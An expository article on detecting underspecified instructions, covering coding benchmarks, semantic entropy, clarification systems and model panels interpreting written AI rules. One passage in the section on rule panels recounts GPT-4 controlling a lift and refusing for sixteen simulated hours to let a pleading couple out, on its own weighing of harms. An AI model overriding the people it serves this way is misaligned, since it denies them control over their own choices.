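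A programmer can recover both deleted words, so the task is still fully determined. If negative numbers were allowed, the sum could be arbitrarily low and the problem would have no answer. If repeats were allowed, five ones would qualify, since no two of them add up to 4, and the sum would be 5 instead of the required 18. The integers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 give 18.

The alterations changed the results on individual contest problems but barely changed the overall success rate. Akli and colleagues found that nearly as many solutions went from failing to passing as from passing to failing. Some deletions helped by removing a detail that had led the model towards the wrong method. On HumanEval, the alterations did more harm than good.

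A researcher who wants instructions with missing information should check, after each deletion, whether the remaining text and examples still determine the answer. Otherwise, the dataset will contain many complete instructions that are just harder to understand.

### Less and more specified sentences

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) introduces DUST, a dataset of 2,123 sentences, each paired with a more specific version. About three-quarters of the sentences come from wikiHow instructions that an editor later revised to add a detail. For example, "Don't spend too much" became "Don't spend too much cash."

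These revisions have an advantage over artificial deletions because a real editor thought the detail was worth adding. Readers may still not have needed it, since most people would have supplied "cash" or "money" themselves.

In their first experiment, the researchers labelled the two sentences in each pair as less and more specified, once correctly and once with the labels swapped. They compared the two versions' perplexity, which is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. Mistral 7B, the best of the models, gave the correctly labelled version the lower perplexity 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

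The second experiment tested uncertainty without mentioning specification. "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" could mean that either man had the telescope, so a model should give similar perplexity to a continuation that says Danny had it and one that says Andrei did. After "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope", the gap between the two perplexities should be much larger. Wildenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in any model, and the gap was about as large after underspecified sentences as after specified ones.

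The models may settle on a default reading, but they also did badly on the specified sentences, where only one continuation was correct. When nothing linked the sentence to the continuation, only one model chose correctly more often than chance. The result may therefore reflect poor comprehension, or a poor test of comprehension, as much as false certainty. The study has no human comparison, and people also have default readings of such sentences. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the findings may not apply to current ones.

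The results still illustrate why independent labels are useful. The paired sentences show that a strong preference by these models was not a sign that a sentence was clear, which a researcher with only the models' preferences might have missed.

### Developers' ratings of programming problems

A third approach asks people to judge texts that others wrote for their own purposes. SWE-bench is a collection of problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and an issue description, which reports a bug or requests a feature, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), OpenAI reported that 93 professional developers had screened 1,699 of these problems.

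Three developers rated each issue description on a four-point scale:

- 0: the description is clear about what a successful solution requires.
- 1: some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation.
- 2: the description is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success.
- 3: the task is almost impossible to understand without more information.

Annotators used a similar scale to rate whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings on each scale and removed any problem that scored 2 or 3 on either. This flagged 38.3 per cent of the descriptions as underspecified and 61.1 per cent of the test sets as unfair. After also screening for a few other faults, OpenAI had removed 68.3 per cent of the problems, and it selected 500 of the rest. At least 31.1 per cent of all the problems must have had both an underspecified description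 and unfair tests, which is most of the problems with underspecified descriptions.

Taking the most severe rating misses fewer real gaps but produces more false alarms. If each of the three developers independently has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a gap, at least one will notice it 87.5 per cent of the time. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to an adequate description, 27 per cent of adequate descriptions will fail. The rule is therefore better for collecting clear tasks than for estimating how common underspecified tasks are.

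In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found flawed tests in at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), all of which had passed the earlier screening. In 49 problems the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked for behaviour not specified in the description. One set of tests, for the code checker Pylint, called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description.

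About 54 per cent of the audited problems, 75 in all, therefore required something that the description did not state. The rate for the whole collection is probably lower, because problems that a model keeps failing are more likely to have faulty tests. But even if the 362 unaudited problems had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would be 16 per cent of a set in which three developers had approved each problem.

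The first developers may have missed these faults because a description can seem clear to someone who has one solution in mind. The faults appear only when the tests reject another programmer's solution that also fits the description. Clarity ratings have the same weakness here as the three courts' opinions that a provision was unambiguous.

### One intended answer and other defensible ones

The tests in both SWE-bench and the altered tasks check for one intended behaviour. They measure how often a model does what the author wanted, but a program that fails them may still follow the description.

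Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give an example from the unaltered MBPP collection. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returns the largest number of any kind, but the tests accept only the largest integer. The description supports the model's reading at least as well as the task author's.

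Richter and Papadakis define the intended program as one of several feasible interpretations, yet they call it "detrimental" when a model repeatedly produces the same program and that program fails the tests. The word is fair for a user who wanted integers, but the failed tests do not show that the model misread the task. Repeated samples from a model often agree on an altered task, and when they do, a failed test cannot show whether the shared reading was unreasonable.

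The researchers list twelve original MBPP tasks that they consider ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. These tasks also cause problems for any comparison that treats the original tasks as clear. For example, if readers disagreed about the maximum of a mixed list, someone making that comparison would record disagreement about a clear instruction, even though the readers had found a gap that the dataset's creators overlooked.

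## Sampling one model many times

Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the "maximum value" task repeatedly, and every program it wrote returned the largest number of any kind. A researcher who judged the task description by how much these programs differed would have called the description clear.

To judge a request with only one model, a researcher submits it several times and groups the answers by meaning. The answers can differ because the model draws each word at random from weighted options. For text, the researcher can ask a language model which answers mean the same thing. For programs, the researcher runs them all on the same test inputs and puts two programs in one semantic cluster if their outputs match on every input. Two sorting functions that use different methods but return the same lists therefore count as one reading of the request.

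Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of answers across clusters. Suppose a user asks for a function to sort a list but doesn't specify the order. If seven of ten programs sort in ascending order and three in descending order, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If every test list contains a single element, all ten programs return the same outputs and the entropy is zero, so the result depends on the test inputs as well as the samples.

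### From unreliable answers to unclear requests

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 as a way to detect errors, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues used it to find hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. If a question has one correct answer, a model that has learned it should give it consistently, while a model that hasn't is likely to give several different answers. Variation among the answers is then evidence that the model hasn't learned the answer, not that the question is ambiguous.

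In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of spread to judge whether a request is ambiguous. They assumed that if a model writes programs that behave differently, the request can be understood in different ways. Their system has a model write some difficult test inputs, then makes many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the sampled programs on these inputs and returns one of the programs if all the outputs match. If any outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous and groups the programs that gave the same outputs. It then shows the model one program from each group and has it write questions for the user about the differences.

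The system flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems from a hand-checked part of MBPP. Ten people answered its questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then solved 80.80 per cent of all the problems, up from 70.96 per cent. But the participants could see the unit tests, which show the expected outputs. Their answers could have corrected the model's mistakes about clear problems as well as settled unclear ones, so the improvement does not show that all 140 descriptions were ambiguous.

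Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, write the system's rule as semantic entropy above zero, so one deviant program is enough to flag a request. Suppose a description is clear, but the model makes a mistake in one program out of twenty. Ten samples will include at least one mistake 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 25 samples will do so 72 per cent of the time. Taking more samples therefore produces more false alarms, but taking fewer makes the system more likely to miss a rare reading.

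Jia and colleagues built a system called SpecFix that rewrites unclear descriptions without asking the user. It looks for a small change in wording that lowers semantic entropy and leads more of the programs to satisfy any worked examples in the description. One description asked for a function to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Ten per cent of DeepSeek-V3's programs swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels. The other 90 per cent swapped the case of the consonants only. The worked example supported the smaller cluster. After SpecFix added the word "Additionally" to show that these were two separate steps, every program was correct.

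SpecFix changed about 24 per cent of the descriptions in two collections, and its rewrites improved the performance of other models by 9.6 per cent. This suggests that much of the problem was in the wording, since a rewrite that suited only one model would probably not help the others. But where a worked example already showed which reading was right, the original description was hard to follow rather than underdetermined. Where there is no example, SpecFix can lower the entropy by favouring the reading the model already produces most often, which may not be what the user wants.

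### Open requests, free choices and missing knowledge

Answers can differ because the request is open to interpretation or because the model lacks knowledge. Researchers usually call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, also consider clear requests that accept any of several answers, such as a request for an example of a desert animal. If a model chose evenly among ten desert animals, its answers would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, even though the request is clear and the model knows the answer. The request lets the model choose the animal, just as an instruction to buy "enough" bananas lets the shopper choose how many.

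Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one has several, and one can't be answered because it lacks a necessary detail. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on five models. Questions with several correct answers received higher uncertainty scores even when the model answered correctly. Questions with a missing detail received lower scores than complete questions that the model got wrong, because the model often picked one interpretation and kept to it. The models almost never asked for clarification.

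A researcher who used high scores to find unclear requests would therefore tend to find the model's factual errors first. The published comparison of scores comes from one fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B. The study left out reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering and might detect missing details more often.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that consistency between samples is guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when there is no ambiguity. Ignorance, in turn, interferes with measuring how open an instruction is, because it can also make samples disagree.

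Runs can also diverge when an instruction is complete. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split full instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models one message at a time. One arithmetic problem first asked how long a boy would take to get ready for a snowball fight, and later messages gave the number of snowballs he wanted and how fast they melted. Average performance fell from 90 per cent with the whole instruction to 65 per cent with the pieces, and the gap between a model's best and worst runs widened considerably. The models guessed the missing details early and still relied on those guesses after the real details arrived. By the end of a full conversation the models had every detail, so the remaining spread came from how they handled the information.

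### Comparing answers before and after clarification

If answers vary because the request leaves a point open, settling that point should remove the variation. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses this idea to measure ambiguity. A model writes several clarified versions of a request, and the researcher samples answers to each. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts, as it did for legal readers, with clarifications in place of readers. The first part is the average entropy among answers to the same clarification, which the method attributes mostly to the model's lack of knowledge. It attributes the rest to ambiguity.

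The question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* shows how the method can succeed or fail. Suppose one clarification specifies the 1967 film and the other the 2016 film, and the model's only answers are "Holloway" (right for 1967) and "Johansson" (right for 2016).

| What the model does once it is told the film | Total (bits) | Attributed to ambiguity | Attributed to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
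| Answers correctly for both films | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly for both films | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Answers correctly for 1967, guesses evenly for 2016 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Answers "Johansson" for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method distinguishes the first two rows, which semantic entropy alone cannot do. But the ambiguity score varies from 0 to 1 bit depending on the information available to the model, even though the original question has two readings in every row.

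*From Answers to Interpretations* describes the last row as suppression of ambiguity. It also describes inflation, where two clarifications mean the same thing but their different wording changes the model's answers. To test whether knowledge affects the score, the paper kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous item scores higher than a random clear one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. On the AmbigQA questions, replacing the larger model of a family with a smaller one lowered AUROC by as much as 4.2 points. Only the answers had changed, so they must have caused the drop.

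They proposed skipping the answers and computing the entropy of the distinct interpretations among the clarifications. Averaged over three datasets, this raised AUROC from 60.85 to 63.34 per cent. The gain came mainly from images and database requests. On AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older method was slightly better, at 72.04 against 71.52 per cent. Even at the improved average, a clear item scores as more ambiguous than an ambiguous one more than a third of the time. The new method also depends on a model to generate the interpretations, and a model that omits a reading when it answers may omit it again when it writes clarifications.

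A clarification can also leave part of the request open, as *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) warns when it applies the same split to semantic clusters. Suppose each clarification of "clean up the old reports" defines "old" but doesn't say whether to archive or delete. If the model then archives half the time and deletes half the time, the method attributes a full bit of uncertainty to the model's ignorance, even though the model isn't missing any fact.

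*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) tries to find the phrase that causes the uncertainty and clarify only that phrase. Its rewrites lowered entropy the most and needed the fewest edits, while rewrites guided by other methods were often larger and could fail to lower entropy. When a rewrite does not lower entropy, it may have missed the unclear phrase, or the model may not know the answer to either version.

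### Information gain

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, look at the wording of the question instead of the answers. The model first rewrites a question x as x′, adding whatever detail it thinks is missing. For each position in a text, a model assigns probabilities to every possible token (a word or part of a word), and the entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure it is about that token. Hₓ is the average of these entropies over the whole question. The information gain is

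gain = Hₓ − Hₓ′

If the gain exceeds a chosen threshold, Kim and colleagues count the question as ambiguous for that model. They acknowledge that a low gain can mean either that the question is clear or that the model lacks the knowledge to clarify it. For example, naming the sport should make a question about the "national championship" more specific, but a model that has information about only one championship may not add it. A high gain is also inconclusive, since adding a long official title could lower the average just because its last words are easy to predict from its first.

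Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to ask for clarification, using questions with a high gain as the ambiguous examples. On ambiguous trivia questions, the trained Mistral 7B reached an F1 score of 83 per cent, compared with 68 per cent after training on the same number of randomly chosen examples. This is good evidence that the measure selects helpful training examples, but it does not show how often questions with a high gain are actually ambiguous.

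Tang and colleagues tested a modified version that compares the semantic entropy of the answers before and after the rewrite. They used four models, the strongest being GPT-5.5. Most of the existing measures they tried, which also included the 2023 clarification method, performed close to chance. However, they tested whether each measure could detect that the model itself could give at least two valid answers, not that the question had two. They note that earlier studies found the same measures effective at detecting questions with more than one valid answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the measures are poor guides to what a model knows than that they fail to detect such questions.

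### When every sample agrees

All these methods work only if the answers vary. Richter and Papadakis tested whether they do, using tasks that other researchers had altered from MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. They used 378 MBPP tasks, each in an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version, along with 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 contest problems. The contest problems were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B each wrote up to 25 programs per task, though most of the reported results use ten.

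Richter and Papadakis measured inconsistency as the chance that two randomly chosen programs for a task give different outputs on a random test input. Altering the tasks raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average inconsistency by a factor of 2.79, as the reasoning behind ClarifyGPT would predict. But most of the altered tasks showed semantic collapse, meaning that all ten programs behaved identically.

| Altered tasks with one behaviour in all ten samples | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3 32B |
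|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

The average and the table are compatible. If 60 of 100 tasks have no inconsistency before or after the alteration, and the other 40 rise from 0.10 to 0.28, the average still increases by a factor of 2.8.

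Some of this agreement is appropriate, because some altered tasks, especially those with worked examples, are not really open to interpretation. The contradictory MBPP tasks are better evidence of collapse. When a description really contradicts itself, no program can follow all of it, yet on more than half of these tasks each model resolved the conflict the same way ten times in a row.

Collapse does no harm if the model settles on what the author wanted. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental if all the programs behave alike and none passes the tests. For GPT-4.1-mini, with ten samples, the rates were as follows:

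| Tasks | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across the three models, the rate of collapse on altered MBPP tasks ranged from 23 to 55 per cent. On LiveCodeBench the rate was about as high before the alterations as after, so most of the collapse there probably comes from the difficulty of the problems. A model can make the same mistake every time on a clear task. Some of the programs counted as wrong on altered tasks also follow a reasonable reading of the task.

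Collapse can also occur when the description rules out the model's reading. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a description asked for a function that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy of each. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, so the semantic entropy was zero. They were all wrong, because a worked example in the description showed that no copies should remain.

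A system that asks questions only when its sampled programs differ cannot help when they agree on a wrong one. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini, and a second model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, about four rounds of questions raised the success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent on the original tasks. For 23 per cent of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything.

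The share of tasks on which all the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour rose to 48.7 per cent by the end of the questioning. The system based its questions on differences between the programs, and these could be irrelevant. If two programs share a basic misunderstanding and differ only on empty lists, the system asks about empty lists, and the answer makes the programs agree without correcting the misunderstanding. A fall in spread after clarification is therefore weak evidence that the clarification settled the right point.

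### Sample size and temperature

Ten samples can easily miss a reading that the model would sometimes give. If a reading has a probability of 0.1 on each draw, ten independent samples all miss it 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). To turn this into a guarantee, let ε be the largest share of unseen behaviour that the researcher will tolerate, and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. If all the samples agree, the number needed is

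k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

rounded up. For an unseen share of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this gives 299 samples, or about 300.

| Samples, all in agreement | Chance of missing a reading with probability 0.1 | Largest unseen share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 25 | 7% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 1% |

A model can therefore produce ten matching programs even if a quarter of the programs it would write behave differently. Raising the sample to 25 cut Qwen3's rate of collapse on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 73.0 to 23.8 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 59.8 to 52.6 per cent. Qwen3's results need some caution because its published pass rates on the incomplete tasks are identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes, which may be a copying error.

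Richter and Papadakis estimate that running the 378 MBPP tasks through Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $13 with ten samples per task and $391 with 300. Researchers can save money by stopping a task as soon as a second behaviour appears, but they still pay for the full sample when all the programs agree. Even 300 matching samples only put an upper limit on how often that model, at that setting, would do something else, and they don't show how many people would read the request differently.

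The most important setting here is temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely options. At temperature τ, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the choice between two readings depends on a single word, and the options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, which both Mu and colleagues and Richter and Papadakis used, the rarer option has a probability of 0.06, and ten samples miss it 54 per cent of the time. At 0.2, its probability is about 1 in 59,000. Two researchers using different temperatures could therefore measure very different entropies for the same request and model.

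In practice the effect was smaller. Richter and Papadakis varied the temperature only for GPT-4.1-mini, apparently on the original tasks. As it rose from 0.2 to 1.0, detrimental collapse fell from 15.1 to 10.3 per cent on MBPP and from 38.5 to 30.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The modest drop suggests that on most of these tasks the model was very unlikely to write a program that behaved differently, whatever the temperature setting. High temperatures also tend to make a model's programs worse, so some of the extra variation will be noise.

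Richter and Papadakis tested models from 2025, and newer coding models may collapse more or less often. Tang and colleagues provide more recent evidence, but on factual questions. They drew 50 answers from GPT-5.5 for each of their 100 curated questions and compared them with the full set of valid answers the model could give when told which reading was meant. The two sets matched for only 21 per cent of the questions. A single request to list all the plausible answers did better, matching the full set for 35 per cent. The mismatches include extra answers as well as missing ones.

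### Evidence from spread and from agreement

The MBPP results give a rough idea of how often a model's answers vary when an instruction has a gap. If every altered task really has a gap, ten samples disagreed on 27 to 50 per cent of such tasks. Suppose that ten samples disagree on 40 per cent of instructions with a gap and 10 per cent of those without, and that 30 per cent of instructions have a gap. Disagreement then raises the probability of a gap from 0.30 to 0.63, while agreement lowers it only to 0.22. If the model also makes a mistake in one program out of twenty on clear tasks, its samples will disagree on at least 40 per cent of those tasks, and disagreement will no longer be evidence of a gap.

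Spread is still good evidence that the model is uncertain, and Richter and Papadakis recommend interpreting it that way. To find out whether the request is the cause, someone has to compare it with the clusters. If one program sorts upwards, another sorts downwards, and both fit everything the user said, the request leaves the order open, even if only one sample in fifty sorted downwards. If one of the programs contradicts the request, the model made a mistake. When all the samples agree, there is no second program to compare, so ten identical programs for the mixed list would not reveal that the user might have wanted the largest integer.

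## Panels of models judging compliance with written rules

Even when one model writes ten identical programs for a request, a different model may read the request another way. Researchers have used panels of models to look for such differences in how rules written for AI systems can be interpreted. In one example, a conversation put OpenAI's GPT-4 in control of a lift and required it to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 kept the doors shut through sixteen simulated hours of shouting and crying because it judged confinement less harmful than infection. The law does not specify how to weigh one harm against another, so another careful reader could have let the couple out.

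Developers use similar rules in training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises responses using written principles, and a model then judges which of two responses better fits a principle. Those judgments become a training signal. If two judges read a principle differently, the trained model's behaviour will depend on which judge the developer used.

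He and colleagues measure disagreement among reasonable interpreters by D(s), the entropy of their verdicts on a scenario s. Their criteria for a reasonable reading strategy are relevance, groundedness and consistency. A scenario is a sequence of an agent's observations and actions, so the measure applies to an agent deleting files as well as a chatbot answering a question. The researchers interpret a wide range of verdicts as a sign that either the rules or the set of acceptable strategies is underspecified. They therefore tested two remedies, rewriting the rule and telling the interpreters how to read it.

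### Five models and 56 rules

The first experiment used a panel of five openly available models: two from Alibaba's Qwen series, two from Google's Gemma series and one from Meta's Llama series. All are older than the leading models of 2026. The 56 rules came from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and the scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model was given one rule, a user's prompt and the response, and answered yes or no on whether the response complied. The models always output their most likely next word, so random sampling does not explain their disagreements.

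On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. Two rules divided the panel in over 85 per cent of scenarios. One requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The other requires a response to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. A rule about freedom of thought and religion divided the panel in only 21 per cent of scenarios.

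For the equality rule, the judges were divided on 94 per cent of scenarios, and the average entropy was 0.81 bits. With five judges, this implies that about 53 per cent of the scenarios split three to two and 41 per cent split four to one. The panel was about as divided on this rule as five tossed coins, which would split 94 per cent of the time with an average entropy of 0.83 bits.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. Under Anthropic's principles, a judge chooses between two responses, for instance by picking the one that most supports equality. The researchers turned each principle into a requirement for a single response, and judges could not answer that a requirement did not apply. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the model supplies it, one judge could answer no because the response does not recognise a right to equality,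 while another could answer yes because the rule has no bearing on spreadsheets. The original principle does not imply that a good answer about spreadsheets must mention equality, so the results describe the adapted rules better than they describe Claude's constitution.

### Telling the panel how to read

The twelve interpretive strategies are short instructions to the judge, modelled on methods that courts use. Narrow tells the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, while Broad tells it to serve the purpose even if that means departing from the text. The other ten adapt canons from *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under Omitted Case, a rule covers only what its text states or reasonably implies. Under Negative Implication, the judge treats a list as complete, so an order to delete "reports and spreadsheets" would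 not cover presentations. Surplus Meaning tells the judge to assume that every word adds something, and Harmonization tells it to look for a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible.

The researchers gave each of the twelve strategies in turn to all five models, using 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table shows average entropy in bits.

| What the response must do | No strategy | Mean of the twelve | Lowest | Highest |
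|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 (Broad, Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
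| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, stayed the same in two and rose slightly in three. No strategy worked best on every rule. Negative Implication reduced disagreement the most on two rules and the least on another.

Some of the reduction probably has little to do with the strategies. Consistent Usage is an instruction to give a repeated word the same meaning each time. The rule about flexibility and human control repeats no significant word, yet entropy on it fell from 0.64 to 0.50 under this strategy. The prompts with a strategy also included a warning that many rules are ambiguous, which the baseline prompt lacked. An irrelevant strategy with the same warning would have been a useful control. The choice of rules also matters, because rules picked for causing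 the most disagreement under one prompt will tend to cause less under almost any other.

He and colleagues also checked whether the strategies reduced existing agreement. They took the average fall in entropy on scenarios where the models had disagreed and subtracted the average rise on scenarios where they had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only Surplus Meaning had a positive result, although the table shows lower overall entropy under every strategy. Both can be true because 86 per cent of the scenarios began with disagreement. If entropy fell by 0.12 on those and rose by 0.30 on the other 14 per cent, the difference would be −0.18, but the overall average would still fall by about 0.06.

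A strategy can also produce agreement without settling what the rule requires. Narrow and Broad both changed many verdicts from the baseline. Suppose all five models find that the spreadsheet answer breaks the equality rule under Narrow and complies with it under Broad. The entropy is zero under each strategy, but someone who doesn't know which strategy to use still faces two opposite answers, or a full bit of uncertainty. Llewellyn's complaint about opposing canons applies here too. Requiring one strategy resolves the ambiguity only if the developer has the authority to require it.

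### Fewer strategies can mean more disagreement

Restricting the set of strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues claim that it leaves entropy the same or lower because there are fewer strategies to draw from. If nine of ten reasonable strategies give a verdict of yes and one gives no, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the developer then permits only the dissenting strategy and one of the others, the verdicts divide evenly and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

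If the ten strategies are sorted into groups, the average entropy within the groups, weighted by their size, cannot exceed the entropy of the whole set, although the entropy of a particular group can. In the example, the divided pair has an entropy of 1 bit and the other eight strategies have none, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20 bits. Restricting everyone to a single strategy eliminates disagreement if they all apply it the same way. The five models evidently did not, since entropy stayed at 0.40 bits or more in every cell of the table.

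The researchers acknowledge that not every restriction lowers entropy, and they suggest that models may fail to follow the strategies. The three increases in the table are small enough to be sampling error. A separate analysis in their appendix is better evidence against the claim. Using one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they began with the two strategies that disagreed most and added others one at a time. After the fourth, additions contributed almost nothing and often lowered entropy, meaning that the smaller set had disagreed more than the larger one. For a rule about minimising existential risks, average entropy reached 0.54 bits during this process, compared with 0.28 for all twelve strategies. The two figures may come from different samples of 1,000 conversations, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

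The mistake matters if a developer relies on the claim to decide which strategies to permit. Narrow and Broad often lead to opposite verdicts, even though allowing only those two might look like a strict limit.

### Rewriting the rules

In the second experiment the interpreters kept their freedom and the text changed. The stated goal is to find the ruleset C that minimises

max D(s) + λΩ(C)

where the maximum is the disagreement on the most disputed scenario, Ω is a penalty for undesirable rulesets, such as long or heavily edited ones, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In practice the researchers minimised average disagreement on a small set of difficult scenarios.

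The panel this time was Qwen2.5-32B alone, run under each of the twelve strategies. Its judgments varied on very different rules from those that divided the panel of five models. On the equality rule, which had divided the five models almost as much as coin flips would, the single model's entropy across strategies never exceeded 0.03 bits, the lowest figure for any of the 56 rules. The published lists of the most disputed rules, about twenty for each panel, share eight rules, while two random lists of that length would share about seven. How underdetermined a rule appears therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher varies the model or the strategy.

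He and colleagues picked the five rules on which the twelve strategies disagreed most and tried two ways of revising them. In the simpler one, a smaller Qwen model saw a rule with three disputed scenarios and wrote ten revisions. The researchers kept whichever produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The reward for a revision was

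0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original

with similarity measured by how few characters had changed. The table shows the revisions they selected, all from a model trained on the five rules together. The entropy figures come from 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for training.

| Subject of the rule | Original demand | Revised demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
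|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and reputation | Respect them | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | Respect the right | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
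| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve interpreters, a single dissenter produces an entropy of 0.41 bits, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 4 per cent of the conversations caused any disagreement. The reductions are very large, and they hold for new conversations. But the model that judged the revisions during training also judged them in the final test, so the experiment does not show that other models or people would agree about the new wording.

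### Agreement gained by changing the demand

The torture rule shows how a revision can increase agreement by changing what the rule requires. A response that gives a pancake recipe does not oppose torture, so an interpreter could reasonably find that it breaks the original rule. It complies with the revised rule because it plainly does not promote torture. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, so the revision turns all of them from doubtful cases into easy ones. He and colleagues point out the difference, although their discussion mistakenly swaps the old and new versions.

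The two rules about risks to humanity may have changed in the opposite direction. A love poem contains no actions that reduce global risks, so all twelve interpreters might agree that it breaks the revised rule. Entropy is zero whenever all the interpreters give the same answer, but a rule that nearly every harmless response violates would be useless even if the judges applied it consistently.

The simpler method changed the rule about long-term risks much more obviously, turning it into a requirement to include at least one original song or rhyme that promotes positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the new rule has little to do with the risks.

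The researchers have two safeguards against this. One is the similarity term in the reward, but it is weak. On scenarios where the original rule has an entropy of 0.9, leaving it unchanged earns 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, while a completely different rule that everyone reads the same way earns 0.80. The term also compares characters rather than meaning, so adding the word "not" barely lowers the similarity score even though it reverses the rule.

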